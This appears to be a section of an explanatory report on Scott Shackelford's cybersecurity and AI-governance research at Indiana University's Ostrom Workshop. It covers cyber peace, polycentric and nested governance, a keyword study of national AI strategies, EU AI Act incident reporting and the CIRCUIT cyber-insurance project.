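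Ung, Lin and Votipka interviewed the leaders, students and clients of a similar clinic at Tufts University. Clients recognized that they needed help, but logistical problems limited what the clinic achieved more often than technical ones did. The study covered only Tufts, but Indiana's clinic also has to fit its work into one semester and could well face similar problems.

A single incident can't settle the matter either. In June 2024, less than a year after the Monroe County clerk's office appeared among the clinic's partners, hackers attacked the county government with ransomware, software that locks files so the attacker can demand payment. The county government shut down for a week, and the attack exposed information about 913 people, according to B Square Bulletin's *One year later* (2025). There is no evidence that students had worked on the systems involved, and a project for one office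 could hardly have protected the whole county government.

A better test would compare similar organizations with and without the clinic's help, much as the Ostroms' colleagues compared neighborhoods with different police departments. The waiting list would make this fairly easy. The clinic could assess applicants when they apply and again a year later, and see whether those it had helped had fixed more of their weaknesses than those still waiting.

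## How the research widened from cyber peace to AI

Shackelford was writing about cyber peace before the cybersecurity program existed. His first book on the subject was *Managing Cyber Attacks in International Law, Business, and Relations: In Search of Cyber Peace* (2014). His curriculum vitae also lists a 2020 book and a co-edited 2022 volume with the term in their titles. The later articles on AI apply much the same ideas.

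### What cyber peace means

The International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency), the World Federation of Scientists and the Vatican did some of the early work on cyber peace. The Ostrom Workshop objects that people too often define the term negatively, as the end of cyberattacks. It considers that outcome desirable but politically and technically unlikely, at least in the near term. States use computers to spy on one another and show little sign of stopping, and programmers keep writing software with exploitable flaws. A goal of zero attacks also doesn't help a town or company tell tolerable risks from intolerable ones.

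Peace researchers distinguish "negative peace," the absence of violence, from "positive peace," which also requires fair and lasting institutions. Shackelford applied the distinction to the internet in his 2014 book. He described positive cyber peace as a network of rules and institutions at several levels that would reduce cyber conflict, crime and espionage to about the level of other business and national security risks. A bank, for example, expects and plans for some fraud every year. The threshold is loose, since there is no common unit for comparing espionage with fraud, but it allows for some attacks continuing.

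Positive cyber peace also rules out some ways of becoming secure. A state that could read everyone's messages might catch more hackers, and a resulting drop in attacks would count as progress toward negative cyber peace. Shackelford supports strong encryption and opposes giving governments "backdoor" access to people's data, according to Bloom Magazine's *IU Prof Is ‘Thought Leader’ In the Fight for Cyberpeace*.

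He proposes to reach this goal through polycentric governance, in which companies, cities, technical bodies and states would each improve the part they control without waiting for a global treaty, and would copy what works elsewhere. One difficulty is establishing who carried out an attack, because a government that accuses a rival of hacking is not a neutral judge. In October 2018 the Workshop held a colloquium on a proposal by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, for an institution that would identify attackers. Participants raised questions about the institution's legal position and about incentives.

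### Is cyberspace a commons?

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project gave the Workshop's annual Ostrom Memorial Lecture that week. He challenged the idea of sovereignty in cyberspace, under which each state would control its own part of the internet, by examining how the network works technically and economically. He also explored whether models of the global commons apply to cyberspace.

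There are good reasons to doubt that they do, besides network owners' ability to shut people out. Cables and servers mostly sit inside a state's territory, unlike the high seas and outer space. The farmers and fishers in Elinor Ostrom's cases could often see who was taking too much, and they wanted the resource to last. But someone who launches ransomware from another continent is hard to see and has no stake in the victim's network.

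The best reply is that Shackelford's case for polycentric governance doesn't depend on cyberspace being a commons, since the idea began with the study of cities. Online security also has the kind of incentive problem that the Ostroms studied. If hackers take over a cheap camera and use it to attack someone else, its owner loses almost nothing, and so has little reason to pay for a safer one. These points justify looking for rules at several levels, but they don't show that Elinor Ostrom's design principles for commons will work among strangers.

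### Elections, devices, blockchain and space

Shackelford and his colleagues applied the approach to several new fields. In *Defending Democracy* (2021), he, Raymond and two co-authors treated election security together with disinformation and digital repression, since voters can lose trust in a result even if nobody has tampered with a voting machine. He also wrote a 2020 book on the internet of things, the household and industrial devices that connect to the internet, and, with Scott Bradner, the article *Have You Updated Your Toaster?* In *Governing the Internet of Everything*, he argued that governance had struggled to keep pace with such devices.

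Research on blockchain began through the joint initiative with the data program. Shackelford also returned to space, the subject of his dissertation, this time with a focus on computer security. *IU researchers aim to protect critical space infrastructure* (Cook, 2024) features his work with Eytan Tepper.

All of these technologies have many owners, cross borders and lack a single regulator, so polycentric governance is natural to try. But a regulator may not learn much about elections, toasters or satellites from an approach that suits all three equally well. Its value depends on how researchers apply it in detail to each technology, including AI.

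### *Governing AI* and the self-driving car

The research widened to AI in 2018, when Raymond, Emma Arrington Stone Young and Shackelford published *Building a Better HAL 9000*, on the need to keep algorithms from entrenching bias. In *Governing AI*, Shackelford and Dockery (2019) then took up the wider question of who should make the rules. They posted a draft that year, and the Cornell Journal of Law and Public Policy published the article in 2021.

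They observed that state, national and international regulators were all considering rules for AI, with little sense of how these efforts could reinforce one another. They focused on the United States, the European Union and China as leading AI powers, and used self-driving cars as an example.

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and write most traffic law. A self-driving car is both a vehicle and a driver, so it falls under federal and state authority. Its manufacturer makes its own decisions about testing and would like to sell the same car abroad.

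Shackelford and Dockery called for new forms of "nested" governance, in which each set of rules fits inside a broader one. A city might choose the streets for a vehicle trial, while the state licenses the operator and a national standard covers the brakes and software. Nesting is one of Elinor Ostrom's design principles, and Shackelford had already used polycentric governance to connect companies' security measures with national and international law. H2O's *AI and the Law*, a casebook for law students, assigns three sections of the article as an overview of corporate and international forms of AI governance.

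Nesting is easier to defend inside one country than among the United States, the European Union and China. American courts can settle a dispute between a state and the federal government, but no court or legislature has that authority over all three powers. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors included a forum for settling disputes among their conditions.

Rivalry between governments makes the problem worse. Spitler's *Rules of the Road* describes their race to dominate the market for self-driving cars, which Morgan Stanley analysts thought could be worth $200 billion by 2030. The race gives each government a reason to favor its own companies. Carmakers may do more than governments to promote coordination, because they would rather meet one standard than three.

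### Counting words in national AI strategies

In *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?* (2022), Shackelford, Asare, Dockery, Raymond and Alexandra Sergueeva looked for agreement among governments by examining whether principles such as transparency and accountability were entering national AI strategies. If they were, states might develop shared norms and eventually customary international law, which can bind a state without a treaty. The "black box" in the title is a system whose workings people cannot inspect. Sergueeva gave the cybersecurity degree as her affiliation.

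The study's design came from cybersecurity. Shackelford had earlier compared how national cybersecurity strategies dealt with subjects such as cybercrime, critical infrastructure and human rights. More than 70 states had published such strategies by April 2020. Many governments saw cybersecurity as a matter of national security, and the team noticed the same tendency in American AI policy. The team also drew a parallel with the dispute over who should run the internet. China and other governments want states to be in charge, while supporters of the older arrangement want companies, engineers and civil society to share in decisions.

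The team examined more than 40 strategies and ran a word-counting program on 27 national initiatives, normally using one document per country. They excluded the European Union because its strategy was regional, and the United Arab Emirates and Kenya because neither had a usable strategy document. The documents ranged from 3,214 to 65,708 words. The team listed keywords for each of seven themes and treated their frequency as a rough measure of a government's priorities. They also had to read the documents for meaning, because many of the keywords have other uses.

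| Theme | What the documents proposed or stated | Terms that could mislead the count |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Uruguay wanted to disclose algorithms and training data; India preferred explanations to publishing code | "Responsible AI," which the team removed |
| Accountability | Russia planned flexible regulation by 2030; China planned supervision from design to use | "Law," "framework," "model" |
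| Security | India proposed fines for negligent companies, with protection for those that test and improve their products | "Social security," "job security" |
| Privacy | Canada treated privacy as a human right; Russia did not mention it | "Private sector" |
| Fairness | New Zealand wanted more varied developers and data; France wanted audits for bias | "Ethical" |
| Human-centered design | Austria wanted moral responsibility to stay with people; China considered shared human and machine decisions | "Human resources" |
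| Public benefit | India hoped to widen access to health care; Singapore planned automated border clearance | "Public sector" |

Public benefit and accountability took up by far the most space, and the overall proportions were similar across countries. Shackelford and colleagues concluded that states were converging on certain principles, above all public benefit, and that this gave them a basis for working together. Countries probably differed most in practice on privacy.

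The word counts only weakly support that conclusion. The accountability list has more than 30 keywords, several of them common in any policy document, while the privacy list has about ten. A long list of common words will produce more hits regardless of a government's priorities. The team noted a similar problem with fairness, which they considered overrepresented because officials use "ethical" so freely.

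Countries can also use the same words for opposite purposes. The count for security includes the wish of China, Singapore and South Korea to strengthen security with AI, as well as warnings in French and Canadian documents that doing so could lead to mass surveillance.

Some of the documents are poor evidence of what states do. New Zealand's "policy" is a report from the AI Forum of New Zealand, an association whose members include technology companies, and Mexico's white paper is credited to the British Embassy there. Even official strategies are usually only plans, and customary law requires states to follow a practice consistently and to do so because they believe the law obliges them to.

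Shackelford and colleagues cautioned that the effect of national cybersecurity strategies was still unclear, which made them an unproven model for AI strategies. They added that principles such as fairness can become meaningless if nobody defines them, and that national strategies often overlook how many technology companies make money by holding people's attention. They also warned that separate efforts by cities, states and companies would help only if somebody coordinated them, and could otherwise end in gridlock.

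They said the American strategy lacked a clear timeline, measurable milestones and enough money. They also found no discussion of human rights in the Defense Department's documents and initiatives. They hoped the Biden administration would cooperate more with other countries and thought talk of an "AI race" made this harder. Kimberly Houser and Raymond had argued in 2021 that countries should treat AI as a shared global good.

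Most of the recommendations are for further research, including comparisons of national strategies with those of cities, states and companies, and case studies on problems such as deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). The team also proposed sustainable development as a common goal, citing a 2020 study that found AI could help achieve 134 of the UN's development targets but might hinder 59. Their most practical suggestion was that governments consider one strategy for data and the internet instead of separate ones for AI and cybersecurity. That would suit the Workshop's own subjects, but it would also help officials, who fall behind when they write a new strategy for every technology.

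### What became of the rules

In 2022 Shackelford and colleagues wrote that no state had a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI. The European Union then adopted its AI Act in 2024, and South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026. The EU's data governance rules, still a draft when the team wrote, have applied since September 2023.

The AI Act turns accountability into specific duties, such as reporting serious incidents, a practice long familiar in cybersecurity. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, legislators did not adapt this definition when they added rules for AI models that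 rely on it. The law, though detailed, can therefore leave it unclear who must report what. When the institute applied the definition to an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, it thought the incident could plausibly qualify only as serious harm to property or the environment.

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. Wu (2025) finds that U.S. states lead in regulating AI while the federal government plays a limited role. Authority is more centralized in China, but local governments there have been important in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it. Wu sees both countries moving toward a fragmented approach and attributes this to self-governance by the technology industry, which increasingly acts as a co-regulator.

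This supports the claim in *Governing AI* that many bodies make rules without much idea of how they fit together, but it offers less support for the remedy. Although many centers of decision have emerged, CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes the geopolitics of AI governance as "in flux," so the three powers have hardly settled into a nested system. Wu's explanation also points to a gap in the 2022 comparison, which did not cover partnerships between government and industry.

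### AI, insurance and CIRCUIT

Both AI articles deal with law and institutions rather than technical alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The 2022 article comes closest to alignment in its discussion of bias. It describes a hypothetical lending algorithm that rejects women more often than men regardless of creditworthiness. A programmer could correct this by raising women's scores. Shackelford and his co-authors used the example to ask what a government should mean by fairness, without building or testing such a system.

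It is unclear how much AI research the program's people have done since 2022. On the cybersecurity program's page, the Ostrom Workshop describes working groups on blockchain, cyber peace and space but does not name AI as a theme. Some of that text dates from about 2019, so AI may be missing only because nobody has updated it. The site menu is more recent, but none of the research programs listed there is named for AI.

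The menu lists a newer project, CIRCUIT, under the cybersecurity program. The Ostrom Workshop does not explain the name. It describes CIRCUIT as a future center for empirical research on catastrophic cyber risks to critical infrastructure, especially in finance. Researchers would model these risks and look for lessons in related fields. The stated topics do not include AI.

CIRCUIT continues Shackelford's work on insurance. An insurer can cover house fires because few houses burn on the same day, but one flaw in widely used software could hit thousands of its clients at once. Policies often exclude acts of war, so a company can't be sure it is covered if a foreign government attacks its computers. Shackelford wrote about that exclusion in *Wargames* (2021), and he has spoken on a podcast from Triple-I, the insurance industry's information institute, about how cyber risks affect insurers.

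The Ostrom Workshop lists four projects for CIRCUIT:

- how government and business should divide responsibility for cyber risks
- standard wording for insurance terms, coverage and exclusions
- the gap in cybersecurity knowledge among small businesses and "entrepreneurial consumers"
- lessons from natural disasters, maritime piracy, and public health and political risk insurance

The project on wording has the most obvious practical use. If insurers agreed on what counts as a catastrophic attack, companies could compare policies, and governments could see which losses no private insurer will cover.
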